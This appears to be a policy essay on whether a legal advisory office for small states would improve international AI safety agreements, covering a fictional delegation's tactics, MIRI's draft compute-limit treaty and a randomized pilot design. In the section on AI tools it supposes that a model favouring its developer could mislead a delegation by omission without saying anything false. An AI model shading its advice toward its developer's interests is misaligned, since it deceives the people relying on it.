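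The Bahamas looks promising on both clauses. Its innovation minister, Sebastian Bastian, wants small islands included in global AI initiatives from the outset and warned that access means little without the capacity to use the technology (The Tribune, *Bastian*, 2026). Prime Minister Philip Davis has urged Commonwealth leaders to unite in protecting their digital sovereignty (The Tribune, *PM Davis*, 2026). Resistance seems likely to come from the United States, China, Google and Meta. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that none of them signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussions.

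If another of the office's clients has privately asked for a cut-off clause, the adviser cannot tell Saint Alder. The adviser can ask each government separately whether it would like an introduction, and say nothing if either declines.

A tired adviser will then write one statement and send it to eight friendly delegations. By the time the third delegation reads it out, the chair will have noticed and will count the eight as one. The chair can tell when the same phrase turns up in several speeches, or when a delegate stumbles over a word that nobody from that country would use. Allies should share the operative sentence but each give their own reasons for it. Saint Alder can talk about its creole test, the Bahamas about hurricanes, and Kenya about fraud in Swahili.

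Allies are also the most likely source of leaks, so the delegation should give them its preferred text and the reasons for it, but never its fallback or refusal point. If another delegation opens with an offer that closely matches the fallback, someone has probably passed it on. The match could be a coincidence, since delegations all borrow from the same few declarations. This is one reason to write "eighteen months" in the fallback instead of the usual two years, as a chance match is then less likely. After a suspected leak, the minister should assume that the other side knows the fallback, and decide whether to move it up or present it openly as a compromise.

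### In the room

In the last week, two groups meet every evening. The ambassador attends the one on testing and the finance official attends the one on funding. An ally tells the official whenever Article 7 comes up elsewhere. The office's lawyer stays in the corridor with a phone. Saint Alder could put the lawyer on its delegation, but others might object, as they did to the IDEAS Centre's director in Cancún.

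At 9.40 on the fourth evening the chair puts a compromise on the screen:

> States should encourage developers to work with qualified evaluators, where appropriate and in line with existing practice.

The ambassador sends a photograph of it. The lawyer replies six minutes later:

> In Article 7 of Revision 4, "where appropriate" lets the company decide. We suggest asking for the sentence "A developer that refuses access should publish its reasons." You can accept "should", but we strongly advise keeping the right to set stricter national rules.

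The message begins with the revision number because drafts change quickly. Advice on revision 3 that arrives while revision 4 is being discussed is worse than none, since a delegate may read it out. When that happens twice in a week, either the office has too many clients in one session or its lawyers are trying to write complete answers when three lines sent on time would be enough.

An American delegate objects that national exceptions will splinter the market. The ambassador has a reply ready from the other side's own ground. Before Bridgetown, Guterres's spokesperson said the summit should recognise that no single model of AI safety can fit every country, Global Issues reported. The funding group finishes early, the Bahamas and Kenya speak in support, and on Friday the states adopt this:

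> States should ensure that independent evaluators test frontier models before release. A developer that refuses an evaluator access should publish its reasons. Tests should cover languages with little training data. States may rely on one another's evaluations and may apply stricter rules, including on suspending a model in an emergency. States will review this article within eighteen months.

Saint Alder has lost the duty on states, the approved list of evaluators and the minimum access. It has kept the languages, the shared evaluations and permission to make its own cut-off rule, which is seven words near the end. A real delegation of two could easily do worse, and might get only the chair's sentence.

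### After the text is adopted

The text does nothing in Saint Alder until somebody uses it. Within a month the office drafts a condition for government purchases:

> The supplier shall provide the latest independent evaluation of the model and any published reasons for refusing access. Paragraphs 3, 5 and 6 of the emergency clause apply to this contract.

The ministry then needs a law for what a contract cannot reach, such as an order covering private users. Parliament will need help with it. In a workshop statement published by UNESCO and CPA UK, the British branch of the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association, delegates from Barbados, Belize, Saint Lucia and other parliaments have asked for training on AI's risks and on using AI in their own work. The office can offer one briefing and a list of questions for the committee. The ministry and the banks should rehearse a cut-off once a year,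 on a quiet Sunday.

The finance official also starts a file for the review, recording which companies refused access, the reasons they gave, and the results of repeating the creole test on newer models. Without that file, Saint Alder will arrive at the review in eighteen months with the same arguments and less energy. The earliest sign of trouble will come if the first AI contract the government signs after adoption lacks the new condition, which would mean that ministries beyond the foreign ministry are not applying the agreement.

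### AI tools for a delegation of two

The ambassador could do some of this work with an AI model, and will almost certainly try to in 2027. Climate talks can have more than 120 agenda items and over 100,000 pages of documents. In July 2025, negotiators from nine African countries met in Bonn to prepare together using AI tools. The tools asked them structured questions, pointed out views they had overlooked and summarised what they had in common. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*, 91% of participants found insights they would otherwise have missed, and they spent 60% less time on coordination.

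Those figures come from participants' feedback after the session, and the people who run ComplexChaos, the startup that supplied the tool, wrote the article. A Gambian delegate said the tool felt like having someone else in the room. That remark is probably better evidence of what the tool is good for, which is helping people who have no colleague to argue with.

*Leveraging AI to Enhance Trade Negotiations at the WTO* (2025), by Collin Zhuawu, a trade adviser at the Commonwealth Secretariat, describes the Cognitive Trade Advisor, a tool from a Brazilian business group and UNCTAD that reads trade agreements and answers negotiators' questions about them. In an experiment it also describes, negotiators without AI ran out of time, a pair in which one side used ChatGPT agreed just before the deadline, and a pair in which both sides used it finished well before. The experiment is too small to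 prove much. Translation is a more certain benefit, since WTO members often wait for documents in their own language.

Zhuawu doubts that AI can follow the real state of negotiations, because most of the papers are restricted and much of the bargaining happens outside formal sessions. Today's models could read the restricted papers if a delegate uploaded them, but the office's confidentiality rules forbid uploading client files. Zhuawu also warns that negotiating positions could leak, and that small states could become dependent on developers over whom they have little influence.

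The advice may also be biased. ComplexChaos uses OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's lead for Africa praised the Bonn project. Nobody has shown that those models favoured the company, and climate negotiators had little reason to worry about it. In AI safety talks, however, the conflict of interest is direct. A biased model could mislead a delegation without saying anything false, for example by describing "where appropriate" as standard diplomatic language and leaving out who decides what is appropriate.

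Saint Alder and its adviser could manage with a few habits:

- Use any good model on public documents: comparing revisions, translating, searching transcripts, listing who said what.
- For the memo and other confidential papers, run an open-weight model on the office's own computers, bearing in mind that its developer may also have an interest in the talks.
- Put questions about a clause to models from two rival companies, and ask each for the strongest reading against its own developer. Where the answers differ, a lawyer reads the clause.
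- Avoid the tools Zhuawu mentions that claim to read a counterpart's personality from language or facial features. A delegate caught using one would lose more trust than it could ever win.
- Write the statement yourself. If ten small delegations ask the same chatbot for three minutes on inclusive AI governance, they will get much the same three minutes, and the chair will hear ten copies of it.

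## Whether better advice would improve AI safety agreements

Saint Alder did well partly because it does not exist. For real delegations, most of the evidence comes from the trade, climate and test ban talks, and it is mixed. It also matters what "improve" means, because advice could make an AI safety agreement better in one way and worse in another. The word has at least four meanings:

1. More states take part in the talks and join the text.
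2. The states that join understand what they have promised and what others may still refuse them.
3. The safety rules are stronger, so developers of frontier models have stricter duties.
4. States and companies carry out what the text says.

### The case for each

States hardly need an adviser to attend a meeting. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported people from more than 170 countries at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Both figures can be right, but a donor with a target of 150 countries could not tell from the co-chairs' figure whether the Dialogue had met it. Advice should matter more when states decide whether to join an agreement. It could make a government more likely to join,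 but a government that learns how burdensome a clause would be may stay out.

The strongest argument for better advice is that it would help delegations understand what they are negotiating. In 1986 most developing countries thought that the TRIPS talks were about counterfeit goods, and a competent lawyer could have corrected them in about a week. But a delegation can understand a clause and still have to accept it, as happened with technology sharing in the Pandemic Agreement.

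A well-advised small state such as Barbados has good reason to want strict rules on AI testing, unless the rules also make AI more expensive or harder to get. A company in California would pay for most of the testing, and Barbados would get the results. Small islands were in a similar position on climate policy, where they wanted a strict limit on warming that other countries were causing. Trade is a poor guide to whether better advice would strengthen safety rules. Good advice on patents mostly helped poorer states win more freedom from the rules, as in the Doha declaration of 2001, because those states bore much of the cost of strict patents.

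There is a decent case that better advice would help states carry out an agreement, but it depends on the state being advised. An adviser can draft a purchasing condition or explain how to report an incident, but the draft will change nothing if the ministry has nobody to use it. Bohanes and Garza found that domestic problems had become the greatest constraint on developing countries in trade disputes.

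### Would Washington and Beijing decide anyway?

Very few countries build frontier models, so the agreement that matters may be one between the United States and China. Their leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). If the two governments set the limits themselves, a better-briefed delegation from a country such as Malawi will have little to negotiate.

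The clearest version of this idea is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects AI far more capable than people to be extremely dangerous, and they want to halt its development for as long as it takes to make it safe, possibly decades. Their draft works roughly as follows:

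1. An Executive Council, which at first has only the United States and China as members, sets policy and the budget, appoints the head of a technical body and approves inspections of suspected sites. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.
2. Every party bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total is a rough measure of how much computing went into a model.
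3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either side can refuse.
4. Parties move all but small groups of AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors can watch how people use them.
5. States outside the agreement cannot get the chips, and may face sanctions or stronger measures if they pursue superintelligence.

Other parties take on the same duties but have no vote on the Council, and they can join its discussions only if the Council selects them. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to follow once the United States and China lead, some for security guarantees and access to computing. MIRI argues separately that the halt doesn't need worldwide adoption, as long as the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

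That is a serious objection to an advisory body, and the draft's own reasoning answers only part of it. Scher and colleagues think that a halt by the two powers without global enforcement would probably last only a couple of years before the next country caught up. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the best argument for including more states is that a regime has to be global to be effective, since bad actors can move or hide their location. So the two powers need other states to comply, which is different from needing their opinions. An adviser would have to work out what a state can demand in return for complying.

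Because the UN's AI talks rely on consensus, more states have leverage through their vote than through anything else. The two powers can avoid those votes by signing an agreement elsewhere, and Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) accepts that the UN process cannot impose binding limits on either of them.

A large market also helps a state in negotiations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an "AI middle power" as a place that hosts no frontier developer but can still use its market, regional influence or regulation to affect how companies deploy models and what they have to demonstrate. Brazil fits that description much better than Vanuatu. Small states would have to buy together to have much influence through their markets.

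Control over the chip supply gives states the most leverage, but no least developed country has it. Fewer than 20 factories can make the necessary chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and Taiwan produces most of those chips. Scher and colleagues propose a special arrangement for Taiwan, modelled on its acceptance of nuclear inspections without being a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

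A poorer state with cheap electricity might host data centres. Threatening to become an unregulated "compute haven" is a weak tactic, because the states that control chips could cut off its supply, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes. Offering inspectors quick access is probably a better tactic. Any state that uses AI may be the first to notice an incident, but it will have evidence worth sharing only if it has a response team.

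The objection is therefore mostly right about limits on training, where an advisory body's poorest clients would have almost no influence. It is much weaker for incident reporting, tests in local languages and conditions on government purchases, which need many states to take part. Even a treaty between Washington and Beijing would leave room for advice if they invited a state such as Malawi to join and promised it access to computing. Someone should then check how much computing it would get, for how long, and whether the promise is in the text.

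### Access to AI or safety from it

Even if advisers help developing countries get more of what they want, those countries may not want stricter rules for frontier models. According to Zeng and colleagues, technologically advanced countries usually stress breakthroughs, competition and security risks, while developing countries stress access, skills and local uses.

Disagreement over support for developing countries delayed the UN's own AI bodies. In June 2025, during talks on the design of the scientific panel and the Dialogue, the Group of 77 and China said they could not support the current draft. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reports that they wanted arrangements that put support for developing countries first, especially in shaping national AI policies, laws and regulation. Global Partners Digital is a critic of the bloc's position, which left little room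 for the larger civil society role it campaigns for. Still, the bloc was asking for something close to an advisory service, though for writing domestic laws rather than negotiating international agreements.

Campaigners from the Global South made similar demands at the Dialogue a year later. CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance* reports that two coalitions asked for publicly available computing and for the climate principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" to be applied, under which richer states have heavier duties. Its summary of their recommendations does not mention tests of frontier models. China's new organisation, WAICO, competes for the same governments with what Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* calls an infrastructure-and-capacity initiative.

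MIRI's draft shows how sharp the conflict can get. The largest group of chips it would leave unmonitored is 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If a university in Nairobi had one more H100 than that, its chips would be monitored.

1. The 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.
2. They reach the 10²² limit in about a week.
3. A month of training on a Swahili model would take about 4 × 10²² operations, so American and Chinese inspectors would have to come to the campus first, and either could stop the project.

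A good adviser would point this out, and Kenya would probably ask for an exemption or a higher limit. The draft lets the technical body exempt activities it considers safe. One exemption for a small language model seems harmless, but sixty, each worded differently, could make the limit very difficult to enforce. A safety researcher might then reasonably conclude that the advice had damaged the agreement.

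AI safety also covers more than frontier models. According to Okolo and Raji, the African Union's AI strategy sorts risks into four kinds: environmental, system-level, structural, and risks to African values. The environmental risks include electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies, and the structural ones include unemployment. An African delegation with good lawyers might win strict rules on those risks and nothing on hacking, and whether that made the agreement stronger would depend on whose risks were counted.

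Some evidence suggests that governments will accept both testing and access to AI. Norway and Finland have called for mandatory testing, but also for action "without widening the gap between countries in access". The President of Finland lists among the call's first signatories the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, whose countries belong to the Group of 77. Xinhua reported that participants in Bridgetown asked for shared computing power and an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The break-ins of 2026 may explain the change better than any advice. But a text that offers both testing and access seems more likely to attract developing countries than one that offers only testing, and drafting it takes some skill.

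The case for funding an advisory body should rest on the argument that states are more likely to keep commitments they understood and chose, not on a promise that its clients will vote for strict safety rules. That argument is plausible, but the trade record does not prove it. A donor who wants votes for strict rules should openly fund campaigners instead.

### Slower talks and outdated advice

Well-advised delegations may also bargain harder, which could delay agreement. They find more problems in each draft, and different delegations can find different problems. The Group of 77 refused the draft resolution in June 2025, and the General Assembly adopted the resolution about ten weeks after Global Partners Digital described the refusal. That delay was short, but this is only one case, and the resolution created a panel and a forum without imposing duties on anyone.

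The usual reply to concerns about delay is that objections do less harm during drafting than after signature, when a state can simply not carry out the agreement. That is probably true of a treaty meant to last for decades. In an emergency, with a dangerous model already loose, a ten-week delay could be far too long. Advisers can shorten the delay by publishing their general objections before the talks open and by suggesting review dates instead of arguing over each number, but they can't remove it, because a client is entitled to say no.

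Another worry is that this help is modelled on trade law, where texts stay the same for decades and an ACWL lawyer's opinion on a subsidy rule may still be right in ten years. In AI, a clause's effect can change while its wording stays the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit could produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ operations when states signed. Their draft therefore lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, and the change can stand for up to thirty days before the Council has to approve it.

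Even an excellent memo at signature would be badly out of date by the time the agreement took effect. The advisory office would need to put an expiry date on its technical advice, as the testing team does on its results, and keep advising clients after that point. The advice can be quick, as it is when lawyers from Legal Response International (LRI) answer questions at climate summits. The client's approval is often slower, since a cabinet that meets monthly will not approve a new position overnight. An adviser can avoid this delay only by having a range of positions approved in advance.

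### Why a simple comparison would mislead

After a few years, the office could compare its clients with states that never asked for its help. The clients would probably look better, but that would be almost no evidence that the advice worked, because governments that care about AI are more likely to ask for help. Bown and McCulloch had the same problem with the ACWL's clients, who had chosen to hire it.

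Suppose keen delegations seek advice and the rest do not. Without advice, the keen ones would score 60 out of 100 on some test and the rest would score 40. If advice adds 5 points, the advised delegations score 25 points higher than the others, but only 5 of those points come from the advice. If the most desperate delegations seek advice first instead, useful advice could appear to do harm.

An evaluator can remove some of the selection bias by matching each advised delegation with an unadvised one of similar size, region, income and experience in the talks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends assessing how ready each country is to govern AI so that capacity building can follow its priorities, and such an assessment would make a good starting score. But it can't measure how much a minister cares. The simplest way to account for that is to choose at random which keen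 delegations get help first and compare them with those still waiting.

### A pilot in 2027

The timing is convenient because the United Nations has scheduled the second Global Dialogue for New York in May 2027, and the next AI summit takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. La Télé reported that Switzerland, the host, wants the participation of developing countries to be one of the summit's main themes. The office's first six staff could serve about a dozen clients and would cost around $100,000 a month in pay, pensions and insurance.

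1. By the end of February, 24 under-resourced delegations apply. Each agrees that an evaluator outside the office may test its officials and see its aims, under the office's confidentiality rules.
2. The evaluator sorts them into 12 pairs of similar delegations and gives everyone a first test.
3. In public, somebody draws lots within each pair. The winner gets private advice for New York. The other waits, but still receives the office's public papers.
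4. Before the session, each delegation gives the evaluator a sealed list of three aims.
5. A week after New York, everyone takes a second test.
6. The office then turns to the 12 that waited and advises them for Geneva. The first group gets no more private advice until the summit ends, which shows whether what they learned lasts.

The waiting list makes the lottery easier to defend, since every delegation that applies gets private advice before the Geneva summit.

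The pilot needs a subject narrow enough for delegations to have definite aims. At the first Dialogue, Costa Rica suggested reaching a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House says this could include shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in several languages. Incident reports and multilingual tests would suit the pilot because under-resourced states can contribute to both and the two great powers don't have to agree first.

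The evaluator should publish the indicators before drawing lots. Otherwise the office will be able to find something that went up.

| Meaning of "improve" | Indicator | When to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| More states take part | Did the delegation speak or submit text on the chosen subject? Attendance does not count. | During each session |
| States understand the text | Score on 20 questions about draft clauses, such as "What could a company refuse under this sentence?" Lawyers outside the office write the questions and mark the answers without names. | Before and after New York, and after Geneva |
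| The rules are stronger | How many of the three sealed aims appear in the outcome? Separately, would each aim make duties on developers stricter or looser? | After each session |
| States carry it out | Has the government named a contact for AI incidents, or put a testing condition in a contract? | June 2028 |

The two questions about strength need separate answers, because a delegation that achieves all three of its aims may have weakened the safety rules with each one. The table omits signatures because an office that knows its donors are counting them will advise clients to sign.

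The pilot can provide good evidence about understanding but little about the other three. The Dialogue produces a summary by its co-chairs, not a negotiated agreement, and getting a sentence into that summary is easier than getting one into a treaty. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* describes the first summary as capturing the main discussions and areas of convergence. By 2028 both groups will also have had advice, so what they carried out can only be compared with what similar states that never applied carried out, and any difference could reflect how keen the states were rather than the advice.

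Twelve pairs is also a small number, so the pilot can detect a large effect but will often miss a moderate one. If the advice did nothing, the helped delegation would improve more in about half the pairs. The chance of it coming out ahead in ten or more pairs by luck would be 79 in 4,096, or about 2%, compared with about 7% for nine or more, so ten is a reasonable bar for success. But if advice put the helped delegation ahead in three pairs out of four, the pilot would reach that bar only 39% of the time.

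A delegation that receives advice may pass its memo to a neighbour on the waiting list, which would help the neighbour but make the advice look less effective. The evaluator can ask each delegation afterwards whose papers it used. If most of the waiting group had read the private advice, the result is very weak evidence of whether the advice works, and the office should repeat the pilot with whole regional groups instead of pairs.

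### Results that would count against the idea

The office's founders should write these down, with the numbers, before anyone gets advice.

- The helped delegations improve more on the clause test in six pairs or fewer. This would happen only about 5% of the time if advice put them ahead in three pairs out of four. Understanding is the easiest thing for an adviser to improve, so a failure here should end the project.
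- They score higher, but pursue the same aims with the same success as the waiting group. The money should then go to training courses, which are cheaper and can take everyone.
- In both rounds, the helped delegations' sealed aims resemble one another, or the donors' positions, much more closely than the waiting group's do. The office would be steering its clients, whatever its charter says.
- More of the helped delegations' aims would loosen duties on developers than tighten them. That would count against the claim that advice makes AI safer, though not against the claim that it serves the clients. Donors should say beforehand which of the two they are paying for.
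- By June 2028, the 24 governments have done no more to carry out what they supported than similar governments that never applied.

A result of seven, eight or nine pairs out of twelve would be inconclusive. The office should then repeat the test at the next session, with new delegations and the same questions, and should not announce a success in the meantime.
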